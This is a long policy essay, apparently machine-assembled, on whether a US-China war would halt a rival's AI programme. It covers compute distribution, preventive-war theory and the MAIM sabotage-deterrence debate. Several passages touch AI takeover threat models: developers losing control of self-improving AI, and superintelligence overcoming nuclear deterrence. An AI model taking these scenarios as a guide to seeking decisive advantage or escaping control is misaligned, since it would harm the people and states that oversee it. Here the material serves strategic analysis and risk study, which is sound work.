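# Would a war between the United States and China stop a rival's AI programme?

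## What an AI programme is made of and how a war could damage it

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies do most of the work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei in China. They use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train large models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code. They then run the finished models for customers. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Many arguments about their rivalry rest on the belief that a major war would stop, or at least cripple, the AI programme of whichever country was attacked.

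An AI programme, meaning everything a country uses to develop advanced AI, has at least eight parts: installed chips, future chips, the data centres that house them, electric power, researchers, money, algorithms and trained models. Bombs can destroy some of these for years and barely affect others. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay about a simulation of strikes on computing, states the intuition that "If you blow something up, it stops working," which is less reliable for an AI programme than for a bridge.

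### The parts and how they break

Chips do the calculations in an AI programme. Because they differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total computing capacity for AI, or compute, at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A missile can destroy an installed chip, and nobody can make a backup copy of one. Its owner can move it by lorry, but can use it again only at a site with spare power and cooling.

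The data centre around the chips is easier to replace than its size suggests. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400-megawatt site, excluding chips, at about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. At the Chinese rate, the buildings for a 170-megawatt site would cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia has cost $6.4 billion, so most of the money probably went on the hardware inside. Huawei's contractors began clearing the land there in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. These are all peacetime figures.

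The supply of new chips matters as much as the chips already installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, the chips sold over the next twelve months will have about one and a half times the computing power of all those sold before them. An attacker who destroyed every installed chip but not the supply of new ones would therefore remove less than half of the computing power the victim could otherwise expect to own a year later, provided the victim still had somewhere to run the new chips. Losing the factories, or fabs, would be much harder to recover from. Nobody can copy a fab or rebuild one quickly, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

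Cutting the power to a data centre idles its chips without damaging them. The 96 sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in November 2026 could together draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials, and the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

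Researchers can leave a city under attack and work from anywhere with a connection to surviving machines. Conscription, closed borders and suspicion could harm the programme more than bombing. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers in the world and that China trains close to half of the top tier. An American programme at war with China might therefore lose some of its own staff. A programme can also lose funding without being attacked. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. A building programme that depends on lenders is vulnerable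 to a wartime market panic unless the state pays for it.

Algorithms and trained models would survive a war best. No strike can undo an algorithmic advance, because it is knowledge held by many people in several firms. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy to a dozen places before or during a war. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI would release the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, so that companies and governments could run it on their own systems. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A country that lost every model it had trained could therefore still download one not far behind the frontier. It would need working chips to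 run that model, and many more to train a successor.

### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

The United States has most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Some sources, including Segal, still use older shares of 75% and 15%, which come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters for May 2025. Because the two methods differ, the drop from 15% to 10% is poor evidence that China's share fell.

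ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at a higher share, about an eighth of the world's total, by counting every chip that Chinese firms can use. Its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is made up as follows:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Reached remotely, in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |

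The 90% range for the total is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the remote chips, the central estimate falls to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total, which fits Epoch's figure well. In a war, China could lose the remote chips at once, because cloud companies outside the country could cut off access without any attack. China would also struggle to replace lost chips from its own factories. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

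American AI compute is concentrated in very large sites. By September 2026 Epoch AI had mapped 86 data centres, most of them in the United States, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It may have missed some big ones, so the world's 86 largest sites hold at least that share. The biggest by compute is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million. Together with Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, Microsoft's in Atlanta and Google's at Pryor, they have about 4.4 million. That is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute China can access, though the two counts date from different months. The largest sites are also growing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

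Chinese sites are smaller than American ones. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres, built or announced by mid-2024, across every region of the country. A missile that hits its target would therefore destroy less compute on average in China than in the United States. But the American sites lie deep inside North America, where Chinese forces have few ways to reach them, and this reduces China's advantage. The advantage may also shrink over time, because CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up with its American rivals.

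The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models followed an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Kimi K3's results in July made these estimates less certain. Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), though this is only one kind of task. That summer CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

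Some of the disagreement over the gap between Chinese and American models comes from how analysts measure it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that laboratories release models at intervals, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next stronger American model, the next weaker one or a line fitted through all of them. Each choice gives a different number of months. Goujon and colleagues call the two sides level in models. On balance, American models seem to lead by several months, perhaps less since July.

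Compute alone would suggest a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, and adds that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by its spies. A war would probably close some of those channels, which would hurt the follower more than the leader. The two programmes can also be unequal even when their models are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China could match American models while the United States kept far more total compute, and therefore an advantage in using AI across the economy.

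### Why some analysts expect a lead to become permanent

People fear a lead of several months mainly because automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, could widen the gap in capability. If human researchers set the pace and capability grows by a steady percentage each year, a country seven months behind stays behind by the same ratio. But if each improvement also speeds up the research, the growth rate rises with capability, and the ratio between leader and follower widens every month, even if the follower makes exactly the same progress seven months later. When growth is fastest, seven months could separate a very good assistant from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important fields.

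This reasoning explains a large lead but not a permanent one. A follower on the same path eventually reaches the same point unless the leader uses the interval to prevent it, for example with weapons or cyberattacks that the follower cannot resist. Strategists call superiority on that scale a decisive strategic advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, when China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up. Segal describes a related possibility, that self-improving systems could leave followers behind permanently, but he is writing about middle powers such as India and the European Union and stresses that superintelligence is not a given.

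CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) doubts that the advantage would follow so directly. It argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. How much a wartime delay would matter depends on which view is right. On the AI Futures Project's view, a one-year delay in 2027 could decide the contest, while on CNAS's it would be a serious setback from which the struck country could recover.

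### Three kinds of war and three kinds of effect

A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI. CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Beijing's wish for unification long predates current AI models and does not depend on any economic gain from the island. Chinese regulators have considered barring Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign plants such as TSMC's, which would make little sense if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its fabs. Damage to AI in such a war would be a by-product. It would mainly affect the supply of new chips, and data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia might be undamaged.

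A state could attack a rival specifically to damage its AI programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to the summary in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that great powers would launch cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or physical strikes on its compute and energy supply, rather than let it reach superintelligence alone. The attacker would choose targets for their importance to AI and would have reason to hit only a few, to limit retaliation.

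In a general war that turned nuclear, warheads aimed at missile silos, ports and cities would also destroy power grids, universities and the firms that make parts for data centres, and kill the people who know how to rebuild them. Either of the smaller wars could escalate into this one.

The effects on AI also come in three kinds. A halt means that the struck country gives up developing advanced AI, or loses the means to do so for decades. A delay means that it reaches the same capability later than it otherwise would have, and the length of the delay measures the damage. Reshaping means that the work continues under a new leading laboratory or country, under state control, in secret, or with more of the effort going to weapons. A war could easily cause both a delay and reshaping.

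Reshaping a programme can even speed it up, since both countries have spare capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute was going to users other than the top laboratories, and a government at war could requisition some of it for a single project. Peacetime politics limit such steps in the United States. Segal recounts how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Attacks on American soil would weaken that kind of resistance. In China, Segal says, the Communist Party already sets the direction.

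### The assumption under test

The assumption is that a war between the United States and China would reduce the struck country's AI capability so far below its rival's, and for so long, that the rivalry in AI would turn out differently. This is narrower than the claim that war would hurt everyone, which hardly anybody disputes. A war could ruin both economies and kill millions of people without changing which country's AI programme is ahead.

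A war's effect on the AI race depends on how much longer it delays one country than the other. If the United States had a seven-month lead and a war set both countries back by two years, it would still be seven months ahead when work resumed. If the war cost the United States two years and China one, China would come out five months ahead. Whether a five-month lead would matter depends on how near automated AI research is by then, and on whether the country that fell behind can still deter the other with nuclear weapons.

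## Theories of why a state that is behind in AI might attack

The country with the strongest motive to attack a rival's AI programme is the one that expects to lose the race. Its leaders would be considering a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy who seems about to strike, though writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. Political scientists developed the theory of preventive war long before anyone applied it to AI. The theory explains well why a state that is falling behind might want to attack, but it assumes that a successful attack would stop the rival from pulling ahead.

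### Why a rising state cannot bind itself

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments ought to be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes cannot. One reason he gives is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The commitment problem matters more here. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one, and no higher authority will force it to. The declining state therefore has to compare a war now with a series of worse bargains later. In Fearon's account, it may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

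Fearon illustrates this with 1914. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and feared that Russia would use it to force Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, to give way in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but everyone could see it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war alone. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble. Historians disagree about how common such motives are. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also cites Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves.

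Fearon puts the argument into a small model. State A is rising, state B is declining, and in every period they divide something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next period onwards. A war costs B an amount c. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if they are patient. B does better by attacking today if

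δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, each side has an even chance of winning today, and a war costs B as much as one whole period is worth. B then attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 57%. Such a small rise is enough because Fearon assumes, for simplicity, that whoever wins the war decides the issue in every later period. If victory settled only the current period and A went on to rise anyway, B would never attack, because A could offer B everything in that period without a fight and a war could not bring B more. For AI, the equivalent assumption is that a successful attack ends the rival's programme for good.

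Robert Powell's *War as a commitment problem* (2006) attributes several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Automated AI research might produce in months a shift that took Russia decades. Powell also describes wars that arise when a state weighs the burden of deterring a threat year after year against the burden of trying to eliminate it. Here too, the state has reason to choose war only if war has a fair chance of eliminating the threat.

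In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a state can reverse. If a rival can see the investment, it threatens war, and the investor holds back and avoids one. The danger comes from investments the rival cannot see. A state may then hope to finish a weapon before its rival can react, and a rival that suspects this may attack on thin evidence, sometimes hitting a country that was not arming. They use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

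### How analysts apply the theory to AI

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both parts of Fearon's answer to superintelligence. Its author points out that satellites can reveal the size of an adversary's data centre, but not which algorithms run there or what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. The commitment problem is worse, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break every treaty it had signed without being punished. The author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Its rivals would much prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to risking nuclear war, but the author sees no reliable way for that country to give the guarantee.

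*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. They expect automated AI research to keep widening the leader's advantage and to determine everything else of strategic importance. They see three ways for such a race to end: one superpower dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks before that can happen, or the developers lose control of their AI, perhaps causing human extinction. They consider an attack likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide it, because the trailing states would then realise that they have one last chance to stop the leader. Not all experts share the premise that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain overwhelming superiority. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and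 colleagues, describes this belief as one of three schools of expert opinion.

On this account visibility leads to war, while Debs and Monteiro expect it to lead to peace. The disagreement depends on whether the leading state would stop when threatened. A government that believes the threat and can pause its project has strong reason to do so, but one that doubts the threat, or suspects its rival wants the pause in order to overtake it, will carry on. Visibility then only helps the rival decide when to strike. AI progress is partly visible, since a rival can watch a data centre being built but can hardly see gains from better algorithms inside it.

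Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the theory against Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. Those Americans assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this. On the same assumptions, Katzke and Futerman reply, China or Russia would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. They find three conditions under which a race would not carry a serious risk of great-power war:

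- America's nuclear-armed rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides how far it has got. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give the project away.
- China believes it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. That requires a very close race, with no time left for safety.

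If China could steal American AI research, it could keep up and would have less need to attack. Security tight enough to stop the theft would leave China with force as its remaining option. Such security would probably also involve concentrating the project at a few guarded sites, where a single attack could do more damage.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a preventive war would follow. They warn that a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. They worry about war as much because of uncertainty about which side is stronger as because of the commitment problem. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and secret cyberattacks could have crippled one side without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues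 find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw the other side's AI improving itself explosively. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

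### What a strike is worth: an invented example

The case for attacking depends heavily on what a strike would achieve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leaders of a trailing country believe that their rival has a 60% chance of reaching dominance, and they rate living under that dominance as a loss of 100. If they do nothing, their expected loss is 60. If they attack, the strike has a 50% chance of success, and the war itself adds a loss of 20 either way. In the left-hand column below, a successful strike ends the rival's programme. In the right-hand column, it only sets the programme back, and the rival still has a 50% chance of dominance.

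| | Success ends the programme | Success lowers the chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a strike | 60 | 60 |
| Expected loss if the strike succeeds | 0 | 50 |
| Expected loss if the strike fails | 60 | 60 |
| Average over success and failure | 30 | 55 |
| Value of the strike | 30 | 5 |
| Value after paying for the war | +10 | −15 |

The leaders have the same fears and the same missiles in both columns, but they attack only in the first. To break even, a successful strike would have to cut the rival's chance of dominance from 60% to 20%. In general, the value of a strike is its chance of success, multiplied by the drop in the rival's chance of dominance and by the loss that dominance would bring. Delaying the rival adds value only to the extent that it lowers the rival's chance of dominance.

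Leaders who feared dominance more would accept weaker results. If they put the loss at 400 instead of 100, a successful strike that lowered the rival's chance of dominance by ten points would just offset the harm of the war. This is the best reply to the view that an attack is pointless if it only delays the rival, because a government that expects to lose its independence may fight for a small improvement in its odds. But it would also have to weigh the harm of fighting a nuclear power, which could be as bad as losing its independence. A strike can also backfire. If a failed strike provoked the rival into a wartime crash programme that raised its chance of dominance to 70%, the strike in the right-hand column would have no expected benefit, even before subtracting the harm of the war.

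The decision to attack depends on what the leaders believe. They could attack because they wrongly believe a strike would end the rival's programme. The theory would then have predicted the war correctly, even though the AI race continued after it.

### Whether the theorists argue for success

Most of the writing on AI and preventive war assumes that an attack would stop the rival's programme. Katzke and Futerman write that military intervention or coercion "could halt" a superintelligence project before it succeeded. Elsewhere they require only that the attacker destroy enough data centres and fabs to remove the American lead. Their discussion of great-power conflict does not estimate how long the damage would last, and the game they use to describe the race lets each state choose only between restraint and racing, with no option to attack. Each state scores 10 if both show restraint and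 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival 0. These omissions matter little to their argument that an American crash programme would be dangerous, because that argument requires only that Chinese leaders might believe a strike would work.

Amadori and colleagues present war as one of three ways the AI race could end. They describe the attack as an attempt to disrupt the leader's programme and as the laggards' last chance to prevent permanent dominance. In their summary, this scenario ends with a highly destructive war, and the damaged leader does not rebuild. They do allow for recovery when they discuss smaller countries. They write that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by cutting off its supplies, but that the superpower would probably have a domestic supply chain within "a handful of years". If so, it could presumably replace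 bombed data centres too, since they are easier to rebuild than chip factories. The war would then only have delayed the leader's programme, and the race could resume with any of the three endings still possible.

*Trajectories to 2036*, a tree of scenarios for human-level AI, counts a conflict as major if it materially changes the ability of the losing side, or of both sides, to go much further with such AI. A third world war that left both AI programmes intact would not qualify. The definition is reasonable for sorting scenarios, but it assumes that a major war would have this effect, so it is not evidence that one would.

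The LessWrong essay on Fearon does not address whether a war would stop a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues write that eliminating such a programme "might not be feasible" and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They give this as one of several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen, but they do not work out how partial success would affect the race.

### Attacks that leaders considered and rejected

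The early nuclear age is a hard test of the theory. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end and had little faith in Stalin's promises, so under the theory they should have been tempted to start a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that the two sides would bicker until Russia had a considerable store of atomic bombs, and then fight an atomic war. Some Americans did want a preventive war. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned him.

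The United States held back partly because officials doubted what bombing could achieve. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the atomic offensive in the existing war plan would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but that the loss would not be permanent and the Soviet Union would not surrender. NSC 68, a strategy paper that officials gave President Truman in April 1950, rejected a preventive war on the grounds that an atomic blow would probably not make Moscow capitulate and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

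American officials had the same argument again over China. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The next spring a State Department planning paper estimated that an attack would put China's nuclear plants out of action for a few years at best, and concluded that a small Chinese arsenal did not justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later. Soviet officials considered a strike of their own in 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border. They asked an American diplomat how the United States would react, and in the end did not attack.

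These decisions fit the right-hand column of the invented example. The planners of 1964 expected too short a delay to justify a war. They also thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, which weakens the comparison with AI. The bomb would limit what the United States could do in Asia, whereas Amadori and colleagues imagine a shift that ends the loser's independence. Leaders who believed in that shift might decide differently on the same estimate of the damage. In the comments on *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a LessWrong post, one reader blames Russell's mistake on the politicians of his day, who talked as if a country could win a nuclear war. Later leaders mostly gave up that idea. A theorist in 1950 who expected politicians to act on such talk would have overestimated the risk, and someone who reads today's speeches about winning the AI race the same way could make the same mistake.

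### Why a losing state might hold back

Leaders can fight a preventive war only over a shift in power that they see coming. A nuclear test is a clear event, but a growing lead in AI has to be judged from benchmark scores and rumours, and laboratories have models they have not released. Specialists disagree about how far behind China is. A government that is unsure of the gap can nearly always justify waiting another month, even if it loses its chance to attack by waiting.

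Leaders may also doubt that superintelligence is possible, or that it would matter as much as the theory requires. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Fearon himself is sceptical. In a more recent essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that could still retaliate after losing the race would have much less reason to start a war over it.

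A bargain could remove the motive to attack. Fearon cites the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they would not attack it. The leader in AI could offer chips, access to its models or a share of the profits. But chips would strengthen the rival's own programme, and the leader could not easily take them back. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared that he would use them to press for more. The LessWrong essay suggests newer kinds of guarantee, such as reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or AI that refuses to help its owner subjugate other countries, but neither exists in a form that a rival government could trust.

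Both countries could instead agree to stop. *Some country will control superintelligence, or create a runaway superintelligence* puts the chance that fear of an enemy superintelligence ends in global nuclear war at more than 5%, but suggests that states might recognise the danger in time and slow down together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to work out when a pause would serve each one's own interest. In the game, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its best choice depends on how far ahead it is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

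Suppose two states are equally capable and the winner takes the whole prize. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, whether a state should pause then depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, relative to how good a safe victory would be. At the higher of the two levels of uncertainty they plot, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if that ratio is at least 0.8, and should pause even while the rival races if it is above about 2.2. Between those values, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. At the lower level of uncertainty, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, because a state that knows what it takes to win gains more from racing.

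Roussel and colleagues call the case in which both states race "Preemption", although neither state in their game can attack the other. Their game also ends when one state builds superintelligence, though they acknowledge that in reality the losing state might carry on. A credible threat to attack could make a pause easier to reach, because a state would gain less by racing if it expected its rival to bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their deterrence proposal on that possibility.

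## The threat of sabotage as a deterrent, and the dispute over it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, to restrain the AI race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, each power threatens to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and the threat is supposed to hold all of them back.

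*Refining MAIM*, a critical essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Unlike that moratorium, MAIM can begin without a treaty, because each state makes threats to protect itself. It also lets AI development continue, as long as no country tries to leap ahead alone.

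### From fear to restraint

The case for MAIM starts from the danger that superintelligence would pose to countries without it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. An American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. A country that let AI systems design their own successors might also lose control of them, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

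AI projects are also easier to attack than to defend, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to protect itself against all these threats would fall behind its competitors. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* supports part of this argument, describing data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

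A state that believes a rival's AI project threatens its survival will probably damage that project if it can. If the leading country expects this, it has less reason to race, and the powers can develop AI slowly while watching one another. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, a think tank, distinguishes the prediction that governments will behave this way from the recommendation that they should try to. Someone could reject the prediction and still want governments to try.

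The threats form an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one step at a time gives its rival chances to back down and can learn whether milder measures are enough. Delaney extends the ladder to nuclear weapons, but thinks China is much less likely to use the higher rungs than the lower ones. Chinese forces have few conventional ways to reach data centres deep inside North America, so if sabotage failed, China might have little left to threaten short of nuclear war.

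### How much a strike has to achieve

Strategists call it deterrence by punishment when a state threatens harm so great that its rival would be worse off even if the forbidden action succeeded. In deterrence by denial, the state convinces its rival that the action would probably fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their plan, MAIM, after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction, which works by punishment. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles from landing, but each could destroy the other afterwards. MAIM relies mainly on denial, because the attacker disables the dangerous project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only some years, until governments can set up a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

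Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND identified a weakness in denial, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue and risk the attack.

A little algebra shows how far this objection reaches. Let D be what dominance is worth to the leading country, R what it gets if it holds back, and S what it is left with if it races and sabotage stops it. Let q be its chance of reaching dominance despite the sabotage. Racing is then worth qD + (1 − q)S on average, and the threat deters only if

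q < (R − S) / (D − S)

If being sabotaged is no worse than holding back, S equals R and the right-hand side is zero. The country will then race unless the sabotage is certain to work. Now take some invented values, with dominance worth 100 and holding back worth 40. If a sabotaged country ends up with 20, because it has wasted money and made an enemy, the threat deters it only when its chance of getting through is below 25%. There are two ways to make that threat stronger without better sabotage:

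| Change to the example | D | R | S | The threat deters if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| The sabotage leads to a wider war | 100 | 40 | −60 | 62.5% |
| The rival offers a better deal for holding back | 100 | 70 | 20 | 62.5% |

A wider war would shift deterrence from blocking a rival's AI progress to punishing the rival. MIRI's essay predicts that MAIM would drift towards punishment, because sabotage would probably only delay a rival, and delay is a weak threat against a government that believes world dominance is at stake. The attacker would then have to threaten things other than AI, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. An agreement to slow down would be safer, and Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also agree to limit its own programme, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a slowdown.

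Delaney counts Chinese attacks as successful if they delay American AI development by at least six months. Most estimates put the American lead in models at about six months, so such a delay could erase it unless American retaliation set China back by as much.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Delaney and Peter Wildeford had already criticised MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and ask whether MAIM has them.

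| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No, AI advances in small steps |
| Attacks visible in time to react | No, projects may be hidden and hard to assess |
| A known attacker | No, AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certain to succeed | Unclear, since work can move and owners can rebuild |
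| Weapons that stay under control | Doubtful for advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project is complete, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. They also argue that the attacker need not be identified, because an anonymous attack disables a data centre just as well as an open one. They are right about the damage, but anonymity makes the threat less useful for bargaining, since a government that does not know who attacked it, or why, cannot tell what it would have to stop doing.

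Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because China has stayed close behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and might protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent. A commenter on their article, defending the original paper, agrees that a small and stable gap would give neither country much reason to attack, but sees danger if automated AI research widens it. The commenter also counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. This makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder more useful than they look, as a trailing country could protect itself by copying its rival's work instead of destroying it.

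### Watching a rival and drawing a line

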